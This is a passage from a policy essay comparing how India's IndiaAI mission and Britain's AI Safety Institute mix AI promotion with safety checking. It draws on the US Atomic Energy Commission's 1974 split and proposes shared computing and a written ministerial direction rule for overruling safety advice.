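Because the institute sits inside IndiaAI, the same mission also pays companies to build models and pays for checking them. The Cabinet's 2024 decision suggests that building comes first. According to the Indian Prime Minister's Office, the mission's purpose is to "propel innovation" and secure India's technological independence. Its safety work includes tools, guidelines and "self-assessment checklists for innovators", which leave developers to check themselves. The institute works through partner universities, whose professors are freer than IndiaAI officials to publish bad news. But if IndiaAI decides which professors get the next grant, they too have a reason to soften their findings.

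#### The Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe enough to license. By the early 1970s, some of its staff doubted that emergency cooling would work if a large reactor lost its water. They needed experiments, but the division that paid for safety experiments was also developing new reactors, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new design called the fast breeder. At public hearings that began in 1972, experts from laboratories the commission funded questioned the evidence behind its cooling rules.

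Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, so regulators no longer depended on the officials promoting nuclear power for experiments. Reactor development went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split did not change attitudes at once, partly because many of the same people stayed in their jobs. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for nuclear power still influenced the regulator. In later decades, however, the industry complained that a regulator responsible only for safety had little reason to care about the benefits it was delaying. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily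 limit those benefits.

The precedent fits India better than Britain. IndiaAI controls the safety institute's money much as Shaw controlled the money for safety experiments. Britain's AISI has its own researchers and a large budget, and the Taskforce doesn't fund it. AISI also can't license anything, so a minister who pressured it could delay or soften a warning but couldn't use it to approve an unsafe model.

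#### The case for sharing

The nuclear case also offers a reason to keep the two jobs close together. The scientists who questioned the cooling rules understood reactors because they worked for the organisation that developed them. AI has a similar shortage of people who know how the most capable models work, and a country that splits them between two bodies may end up with two weak teams. Staff who help a ministry use AI also see failures in ordinary offices that laboratory tests may miss.

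Computing is another reason to share. At the average price of 115 rupees per GPU hour, the 20.46 crore rupees that India set aside for safety work would buy about 1.8 million hours if all of it went on computing, a tenth of the hours that Sarvam alone received. India's AI Safety Institute could do far more if it could use the mission's machines without paying for them.

A government can let its AI programmes share experts and machines without giving them joint control of the results. In India, the ministry could fund the institute directly and let IndiaAI supply the computing. IndiaAI could then cut off the institute's access to some machines after an unwelcome finding, but not the salaries of the institute's staff.

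In the UK, the Cabinet Office could borrow a rule that already applies to public money. If a minister insists on spending that the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the officer asks for a written direction. The minister takes responsibility by signing it, and the government normally publishes it. The same rule could apply when the Taskforce wants to use an AI system in public services against AISI's advice. Narayan could still go ahead, but he would have to sign a direction and send it, with any security details removed, to the committees that follow AISI, so that MPs would know about his decision.
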